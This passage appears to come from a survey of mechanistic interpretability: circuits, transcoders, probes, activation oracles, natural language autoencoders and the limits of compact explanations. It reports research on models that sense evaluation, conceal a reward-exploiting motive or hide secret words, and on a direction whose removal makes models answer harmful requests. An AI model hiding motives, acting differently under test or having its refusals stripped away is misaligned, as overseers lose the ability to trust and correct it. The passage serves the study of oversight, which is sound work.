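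Another circuit let the researchers predict mistakes on new inputs. It closes one bracket or two at the end of a list depending on the average of a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. Suppose it closes two when the average is above 0.1. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so it correctly closes both. Among 50 tokens the average is 0.04, so it closes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made the model close two brackets on a simple list by putting extra open brackets in an earlier comment. The failure on long lists also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

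This is better evidence of understanding than a match on test data, because the circuit's description led to correct predictions for inputs unlike those used to find it. But each circuit covers only a single choice between two answers, and interpreting it took a researcher about a day. In the bracket circuit, six important channels had 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of them unrelated to the task.

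*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended the work from circuits to single weights. A substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a translation between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

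### Different parts that fit equally well

Even if a set of parts reproduces a network's behaviour, a different set may do so equally well. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. When they added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller one had missed, while others were versions of features it already had. Many features in the larger autoencoders could also be split into more general ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, could be split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The features therefore depend partly on the autoencoder size the researcher chooses, and none of the sizes tested gave a complete list of basic parts.

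Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but no feature was active on all 12. Features also tended to be more specialised in larger transcoders.

Random starting values also matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those values and counted the features that appeared in both. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other transcoder. With a million, only 22,000 did. Most of the matching features in the smaller transcoders, and about half in the largest, were near copies of single neurons. Many of the others stayed close to their random starting directions throughout training, which suggests they were somewhat arbitrary.

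Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their small exclusive-or network. They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that carry it out. A group counted as a match only if changing its neurons changed the network's answer in the same way that changing the corresponding intermediate value changed the algorithm's answer. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

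Of the many small networks tested this way, fewer than 2% had exactly one such match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as we can use it to predict and change the network's behaviour. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, it wouldn't matter which of the 159 matches a researcher found, because they all predict the effects of the tested interventions.

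This reply is convincing for questions that the tests cover. It is weaker for new situations, where explanations that passed the same tests can lead to different predictions, as in the example where C stayed on after B was turned off. Researchers can sometimes choose between such explanations by trying an intervention for which the predictions differ, but only if they know of both explanations. The reply also doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network really uses, a question that may have no single answer.

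### The unexplained remainder

Ameisen and colleagues use "dark matter" for the part of a model's activity that their features do not capture. It could be noise that has no effect on the output, features that the transcoder has not learned, or structure that a short list of features cannot represent. There is evidence for each.

Some of the reconstruction error matters to the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that when researchers built circuits from autoencoder features and kept the reconstruction errors as extra nodes, removing some of these error nodes severely disrupted the model. The circuits they interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. Some of the error may still be harmless. In the comparison with neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski could lower the reconstruction error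 further without bringing the token probabilities any closer to the original model's.

Missing features probably account for much of the remainder, since the error keeps falling as transcoders grow. Ameisen and colleagues say their transcoders are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. In one test, they gave Claude a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal.

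Larger transcoders may still not recover everything. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the errors of sparse autoencoders and found that a linear formula could predict about half of the error from the original activations. The other half seemed to contain fewer features that an autoencoder had not yet learned, and larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same texts as smaller ones. Some structure may not suit the method. For example, a single two-dimensional circle represents the days of the week, but an autoencoder has to approximate it with separate directions. Other structure may be spread thinly over many neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they have no way to describe combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

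A small average error would not show that the remainder is safe to ignore. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, and omitting it adds an error equal to half the layer's normal variance on that token. The average reconstruction error then rises by 0.00005 percentage points. Training would barely penalise the transcoder for omitting this feature, and nobody would notice the omission from the average error, even if the feature determined whether the model wrote malware.

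Researchers may also leave unusual tokens out of the average. Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens whose activations were more than 20 times larger than normal, in both training and testing. This was reasonable for their purposes, since almost all the discarded tokens came first in a text, but the published error doesn't include them.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows a local failure. The researchers edited a language model's weights to change one fact, then analysed the edited model with a transcoder trained before the change. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but barely changed on prompts about similar facts. The completeness score fell by only about 0.06 on the affected prompts, because the error terms accounted for most of what the transcoder no longer captured. Training the transcoder further on the edited model, using general encyclopaedia text,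 did not restore the replacement score.

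## Forecasting a large model's behaviour from its internal readings

Someone who only wants to forecast a model's behaviour may not need to identify all of its parts. If a certain pattern of activations usually comes before a wrong answer, it can serve as a warning even when nobody knows what produces the pattern.

It is hard to tell how much of such a forecast comes from the internals, because activations contain a lot of information about the prompt, which anyone can read directly. Suppose a model usually fails on very long questions. A classifier trained on its activations could predict the failures well by detecting long questions, but so could someone who counted the words. A fair test compares a forecaster who sees the internals with one who sees only the prompt and the model's past outputs. The first forecaster might still do better, because the internals depend on what this particular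 model has learned. For example, nobody can tell from a question about a minor poet's birthplace whether the model has learned the answer.

Many studies leave out this comparison, partly because the methods were first used to answer a different question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the late 2010s used classifiers to find out whether a layer's activations contained information such as sentence length. The text contains the same information, but that only matters when a study claims that the internals help to predict behaviour. According to *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), such studies commonly compare their classifiers with random directions or surface features of the text, which are fairly easy to beat.

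In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show that a method for interpreting activations can pass its tests by recovering the input text from them and answering from general knowledge. They tested methods in which a language model answers questions about activations, such as naming a country's currency from the activations for a text that mentions the country. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better method was right 64% of the time across six kinds of fact. The same model was also right 64% of the time when it read the text and saw no activations. On Ministral 8B, accuracy was 68% from the text and 61% from the activations.

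### Predicting whether an answer will be right

The simplest forecasting tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. To train one to predict whether a model will answer correctly, researchers run the model on many questions, record the activations at the end of each question, and note whether the answer was right. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out that a probe adds almost no computation to a model already in use, because the model computes the activations anyway. The probe can make its prediction after the pass over the prompt, without the hundreds of passes needed to write the answer.

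Most studies score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that linear probes on the question alone can predict whether the answer will be correct. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. The probe therefore does more than measure length, but a programmer who read the task might also predict fairly well whether the model would fail.

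Probes have less of an advantage when they are compared with stronger baselines. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. The probe read only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, and had an AUROC of 0.758 on 412 answers to 165 questions. Simple surface features did about as well at comparing answers to different questions, and a fine-tuned language model did better than the probe. The activations still carried some signal for telling apart two answers to the same question, where the question's difficulty is no help.

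*Confidence Without Cause* used probes to predict whether a model's answers to a family of physics questions would be sensitive to shortcuts. On 135 families, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760, well above the 0.599 of a classifier based on the model's written reasoning. But a simple formula based on the spread of the model's output probabilities reached 0.727, and 135 families are too few to tell whether the probe or the formula predicts better. With false alarms allowed on 10% of the families that were not sensitive, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the formula missed 64%.

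The timing of the comparison matters too. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried to predict whether a model would intervene or hold back. Before the model reasoned, probes were only modestly better than a classifier that used the words of the prompt, but afterwards they were much better. The reasoning therefore added information, but an outsider could have read it too, and the classifier was given only the prompt.

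In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in the activations that largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Removing it from 13 open models made them answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These interventions are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because they show that the models use the direction, but they don't show that a probe would forecast refusals better than a person who reads the request.

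### Translating activations into text

A researcher trains a probe to answer one question, chosen in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made their oracles from copies of the models they wanted to study. They put placeholder tokens before the question in the oracle's prompt. At each placeholder, they take an activation vector from the other model, rescale it to the magnitude of the oracle's own activation vector there, and add the two together.

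They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about hidden instructions that the other model had received, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the ones that produced the activations

The last kind needs no human labels because any text supplies the answers. Training took only 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

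One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internals. Another test used models trained on facts about 100 fictional people. The prompt gave only a person's name, so the oracle could not find facts such as the person's favourite food in the text. It answered questions about these facts correctly about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while open models without oracle training were right about 5% of the time. The oracle's accuracy is low, but these results are better evidence that it reads the internals than the currency questions are.

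Oracles make confident mistakes. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues did not train theirs to express uncertainty, so those oracles usually guess. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that may fail to report particular concepts even when the activations contain them.

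Newer oracles try to fix some of these problems. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives the oracle activations from every layer and devotes a quarter of its training to predicting what the other model will write next. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tests whether an oracle is only recovering text by giving it activations from the same tokens after different preceding text and checking whether its answers change. The paper's improved oracles did significantly better on this test.

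In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together:

1. The verbaliser receives the activations at one token and layer, and writes a description of a few paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
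3. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

This procedure doesn't directly reward true or even readable descriptions. The researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text, which gives the verbaliser a readable style to start from. By the end, the reconstruction error was between 20% and 40%, on the same measure used for transcoders.

The two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

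### Words prepared in advance

Anthropic researchers had earlier found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit.

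The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

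A person could also guess "rabbit" from the first line, so the description adds little to reading the prompt. The intervention shows that the model's activations at the line break influence a word several tokens later, which a reader couldn't learn from the prompt.

Another experiment makes it less likely that the edit simply promotes whatever word it contains. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions said that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match, odd numbers became much more common.

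Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model switched to it. In one, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the most obvious clue in the prompt. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The internal readings gave advance notice of something a reader would probably not have expected. But the five conversations were chosen because the switch occurred, so they cannot show how often the same signal would be a false alarm.

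### Checking the descriptions

A description's claims about the text are easy to check, and many are false. For the couplet, the autoencoder quoted earlier lines that did not exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. They could not test whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model is planning or has concluded.

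For those claims, the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed as expected when the situation did. One use of the descriptions is to detect when a model treats a task as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in a common coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the rate. But the rates aren't reliable as absolute figures. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed awareness of a test less often than the model's own written reasoning did, partly because the researchers read only 50 tokens from each long answer.

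Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that more training made the descriptions better for predicting behaviour but also increased their unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing down the range of activations that would fit it, rather than for reproducing one exact set. This kept the gains in prediction while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

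*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that scores on all its tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training on Qwen3-8B. After that, some kept improving while others got worse, including one on whether descriptions mention the method behind a mathematical answer. One likely reason is that quoting the text is an easy way to help the reconstructor. In a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, the longest verbatim quotation averaged about 11 tokens. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of text, without a description, had an error of 36%, compared with about 20% for the full system.

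Qwen3-8B was better at guessing an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the activations held information that the model could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, read only the essay and did far better than Qwen3-8B did with either source.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of what internal readings add to forecasts of a model's behaviour. The researchers collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations and tested what caused it. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function that picks random numbers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

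They then asked a forecaster, usually Claude Opus 4.8, whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. One forecaster saw only the conversation. Others could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times.

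None of the tools improved the forecasts overall for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the forecaster, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings for the tools did not change it. The tools improved some answers, but these gains were offset by cases where they misled the forecaster. Their output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely a connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly named the cause only 0.6% of the time.

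Bazzani and Mossing had a similar problem with a narrower task. They showed the Qwen3-8B model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked, and tried to tell from the activations whether the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improvements to the autoencoder helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Alternatively, current tools may fail to extract information that is there, or finding it may require combining activations with weights.

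Anyone with the model could have run the edited prompt, which would have been more reliable than any of the forecasters. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues treat the experiment as a stand-in for cases where no such check exists, for example when a model behaves well only because it has recognised that it is being tested. They also selected behaviour with a clear cause in the prompt, which may favour a forecaster who reads the prompt. The result is still a bad sign for the tools, because people want to use them to answer this kind of question.

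### Reading weights without running the network

All these methods require running the model at least to the end of the prompt. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), researchers at MIT introduced the term "weight-space programming" on 2 November 2026 for having a general language model read and write another network's weights directly. In their experiments, GPT-6 Astra identified the game that a small network had learned to play, and repaired a failing controller for a simulated car by changing 3.5% of its weights.

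In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested this kind of reading by training image classifiers with about 125,000 weights and giving Claude Opus 5.5 every weight as text, rounded to three decimal places. The model had no tools and could not run the networks.

It did some calculations well. For example, it correctly worked out that one network had been trained for only about three steps. The file contained running averages that start at 1 and keep nine tenths of their old value at each step, and many were close to 0.9³, or 0.729.

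Claude was much worse at identifying what the networks did. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of vehicles and animals. In the standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found that these four belonged together but gave them the names from the standard order, and its interpretations were wrong for all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

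The class names therefore seem to have come from Claude's memory of well-known datasets. Most of these results come from single runs. Following 125,000 weights without a calculator may also be too hard for any reader, so the study doesn't show what a model with tools could do.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to work out the output of a tiny one-layer transformer from its weights and input. The model succeeded only when the researchers broke the calculation into explicit steps. Because this far larger model repeats the transformer's calculation, it saves no computation compared with running the transformer itself.

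Ahmed also describes a result from the MIT experiments that relates more directly to safety. The language model could not identify which of two other language models was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users, from their weights alone, but it could once it had access to their attention patterns, which exist only when the models run.

### Models before and after fine-tuning

Comparing two versions of a network is easier than analysing one from scratch, because most of the weights' effects cancel. Suppose we change the last weight of the tiny exclusive-or network from -2 to -1, so that y = h1 - h2. This can change the output only when h2 is above zero, that is, when x1 + x2 is above 1. Of the four possible pairs of 0 and 1, only (1, 1) meets this condition. Its output changes from 0 to 1, so the network now computes "or".

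Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can change too many of a large model's weights to follow by hand. Ahmed mentions Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains added weights to make a model describe such changes in words. Most other methods run the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and subtract one set of activations from the other. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies autoencoders to these differences.

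Karvonen, Chua and colleagues gave such differences to their oracles for six models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. An automated investigator that used the oracles scored an average of 2 out of 5, meaning it found the subject of the fine-tuning but not that the advice was bad. An existing method scored about the same but needed much more adjustment for each task. Both did slightly better than methods that used only the models' outputs.

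Internal readings have also helped automated investigators find a motive that a model was trained to conceal. Anthropic fine-tuned a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, which gave it dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, the investigators found the common cause of these habits 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% without one.

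These successes may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces of that subject in a model's activations even when the prompt is unrelated, so an investigator can look for concepts that the prompt does not explain. When Gemma misdescribed the random-number function, the cause was a pair of words in the prompt, so finding those words in the activations would not have seemed unusual.

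### Performance in new situations

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and this may not separate new ones, so a probe can become less accurate when the task or the amount of reasoning changes. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that linear probes could predict success on trivia questions but were less effective for mathematics. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64 when GPT-OSS-20B used long reasoning, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.76. The activations still contained information that the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, could not extract.

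Oracles transfer better in one respect, since those that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained only on activations from the original models still worked on fine-tuned copies. But results can depend on small choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could change their oracles' scores by 10 percentage points. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, with the options in both orders in case the oracle favoured the later one. In the search for Haiku's hidden motive, the output of autoencoders trained just before the middle of the network mentioned the flawed scoring system, while the output of those trained two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits.

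Training on the results of past experiments transferred more widely. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved on new conversations, on artificial conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on questions with planted hints. They predicted almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the text.

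A model might predict its own behaviour better than another model could, because it can use its own internal state. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on records of their own behaviour and of each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the improvement in prediction after training seems to have come from the records.

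## What full mechanistic interpretability can aim for

Researchers use forecasting tools to answer one question at a time, but many started with a larger aim. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the ambitious hope that people will be able to read a neural network the way they read a computer program. Other researchers use phrases like "full understanding" for different goals, which need different kinds of prediction.

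### Four goals

A readable account of every component would explain what each one does in every context. For the tiny exclusive-or network, the account could be that h1 adds the inputs, h2 measures how far the sum exceeds 1, and the output is the sum minus twice the excess. With this account, a person can work out the output for any input, including (2, 0), where the rule "exactly one input is on" fails. Such an account lets a person replay the network, and may give a shortcut if it is much shorter than the weights. It does not automatically give a guarantee. Rule 110, for example, fits on one line, yet its patterns have no apparent shortcut.

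To rule out dangerous behaviour, a developer needs a guarantee, or at least an estimate of its probability that is low and well supported enough to rely on. The developer may get either without explaining most of the network. For example, the proof that the tiny network's output never exceeds 1 needed only two cases and did not mention exclusive-or.

An algorithmic explanation can be useful even if it is too long for anyone to read, as long as a computer can use it. ARC's matching sampling principle concerns explanations of this kind, which would produce estimates. A verifier's proof with millions of cases is also too long to read, but it produces a guarantee.

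Tools for answering particular questions can be far less complete. To detect whether a model is treating a prompt as a test, an engineer needs only a measure of that property with a known error rate. To find out why a model answered in Russian, the engineer can rerun it with parts of the prompt changed and see which changes affect the language of the answer.

### Why a trained network may have no compact description

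Lillicrap and Kording doubt that people will find a readable account of networks that do complicated tasks. Their argument has four premises:

1. People need a compact description of a system to understand it in a useful way.
2. Much of the world consists of particular facts that nobody could work out from a few general principles.
3. A network that performs well in such a world must store a great many of these facts.
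4. A much smaller description would leave most of the facts out, so it would perform badly.

If all four are right, a capable network has no description that is both compact and good enough to do the network's job.

Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the second premise with balloons. Adults know that some balloons are rubber and others are foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. These facts do not follow from a general theory, and people know similar facts about thousands of other objects. They cite estimates that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object and store over a megabyte of information about their own language.

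The code that creates a network can still be short. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, because the facts about those objects come from the training data.

Lillicrap and Kording rank tasks by how hard they are to compress. Tic-tac-toe is easy, since a player who follows three rules never loses. Go is much harder. If a game has 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices each, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games, and a rule that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Lillicrap and Kording think any small set of rules for Go would leave out a lot of useful information, because importance falls slowly from one rule to the next. If there were a million rules and the importance of the nth were proportional to 1/n, the first 100 would account for only 36% of the total. They expect a system that handles a broad range of human tasks to be even harder to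 compress than a Go program, since people can play Go and also know about unrelated things such as balloons.

Some of the premises are better supported than others. Lillicrap and Kording limit the first to the kind of understanding people have achieved so far, and allow that a superhuman AI might understand a network that no person could. For the fourth, they cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Researchers could not easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to interpret. This evidence reflects the methods available in 2019, when the paper was written.

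Go also fits the argument less well than balloons do. AlphaZero learned Go from the rules alone, by playing against itself, so its weights contain no facts about the outside world. The rules, the training code and the random seed would reproduce its weights if the computer did every operation in the same order. In that sense the weights have a very short description, but nobody can use it to choose a move without repeating the training. People lack a description for Go that is both short and quick to use, whereas for balloons there may be no short description at all.

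The same problem prevents us from using training code to predict a large language model's behaviour. The code and data together determine the weights, but recreating a model with 70 billion weights from 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 45 trillion times as many as one forward pass. Lillicrap and Kording value the code because people can understand it, change it and build new systems with it. They advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

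They also suggest a demanding test of understanding. A useful language for describing trained networks would let people write a powerful network without training it. ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest number passes this test on a very small scale, but ARC could not explain most of the neurons in the trained network that inspired it. People can therefore build a system that does a task without understanding another system that does it.

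### Complete formal knowledge without understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this gap between exact knowledge and scientific understanding the "strange paradox" of interpretability. Physicists start with observations and look for mathematics that describes them, whereas interpretability researchers start with the exact mathematics and have to do experiments to find out what it means.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain the gap with three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr introduced. The implementation level covers how the system physically computes, which for a neural network means multiplying matrices on a chip. The algorithmic level covers the steps and representations the system uses. The computational level covers what the system is trying to achieve and why its strategy is appropriate. Complete knowledge of the network's internal state gives us the implementation level,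 but researchers have to discover the other two.

An explanation can give the right outputs and still describe the wrong algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires the intermediate values to match the network's activations at each layer. For example, the formula

x1·(1 - x2) + x2·(1 - x1)

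gives exclusive-or when the inputs are 0 or 1, like the tiny network. But for the input (1, 1), both terms in the formula are 0, while the network's hidden units are 2 and 1. The formula is behaviourally faithful on those four inputs but not explanatorily faithful, and at (2, 0) it gives 2 instead of the network's 0. The account based on the sum and its excess over 1 matches the hidden units, and also gives the right answer at (2, 0).

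Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to find. This idea is hard to apply in practice because Méloux and colleagues found 159 equally good matches in one tiny network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a partial answer to the compressibility argument. They want to explain how a network generalises, or handles inputs it has not seen before. A network can generalise only if it has learned some regularity, and a regularity can by definition be captured in a shorter description. Facts about balloons may be incompressible, but the ability to use them in a new sentence is presumably not just another list of facts.

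This does not show that people can understand the regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They consider mechanistic interpretability intractable without it. They also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or combine many unreliable rules of thumb. The conjecture could fail even for real regularities. In the Go example, a good method of evaluating positions generalises to new ones, but nobody knows how to state it compactly.

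### From the whole network to the parts that matter

Even if a large model has no compact description, people might understand the parts that matter to them. For example, suppose a program stores 30,000 encyclopaedia entries of 1,000 characters each and prints the entry for whatever word the user types. Nobody can reduce its 30 million characters to a page, but we can explain how it works in one sentence. We can predict its response to "balloon" by looking up one entry, and we can find out whether it can ever print a recipe for explosives by searching all the entries once.

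The toy models that stored training examples in superposition suggest that trained networks are unlikely to keep their facts and methods so neatly apart. How closely a real network resembles the encyclopaedia is an empirical question, and the compressibility argument does not settle it.

Lillicrap and Kording discuss a similar objection based on physics. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough for many accurate predictions. They reply that atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry the effects of everything the animal has experienced. The units of a trained network also differ from one another. Lillicrap and Kording accept that an approximate model could be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements, and deny only that a compact model could do the complicated tasks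 a brain does. A description used to predict whether a network will deceive its user does not need to be able to do everything the network can, such as play Go.

Ruling out a behaviour is harder, because the cause could be anywhere in the network. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output only if a certain score exceeds a threshold, and the part we understand always keeps the score at least 5 below it. The other 1,000 contributions to the score are unexplained. If each can add at most 0.001, together they add at most 1, so we can guarantee that the score never reaches the threshold without understanding any of them.

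If each of 1,000 contributions can add or subtract up to 0.01, the total could reach 10 and the guarantee fails. An estimate might still be reassuring if the contributions mostly cancel, as the noise that weakened the compact proofs did. But an attacker who can choose the input may find one that gives many of the contributions the same sign.

The compressibility argument is therefore a serious obstacle to a readable account of the whole network. It is an obstacle to ruling out dangerous behaviour only if nobody can put a small enough limit on the effects of whatever remains unexplained. It does not apply to ARC's unreadable explanations, which may be about as long as the weights, or to most tools for answering particular questions.

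### New evidence that neurons are readable

The hope of a readable account has recently gained some support. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its understandable building blocks. In 2019 Cammarata helped find the circuit that researchers first used to illustrate superposition. The circuit seemed to show an image model storing a car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says this interpretation was a mistake, because no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

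Researchers found almost no understandable neurons in the final layer of the same image model. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Models across a 300-fold range of sizes gave similar results. Neurons in the smaller models responded to broader categories, such as cars in general, rather than to unrelated things.

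Cammarata describes preliminary checks on the language model Qwen3-32B that treat a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. About 90% of the cases had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things may have started with one and developed the other during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

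These percentages depend on how strong an activation has to be before it counts, and on how similar two jobs must be to count as one. They also measure whether a person can name a neuron's job, which is easier than predicting how active the neuron will be on a new text. Even a complete list of names would be too long for a person to hold in mind, though a computer could search it. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLP blocks, so describing each in ten words would take 16 million words.

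Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that single neurons can be useful without explaining the rest of the network. They chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods and helped an automated auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

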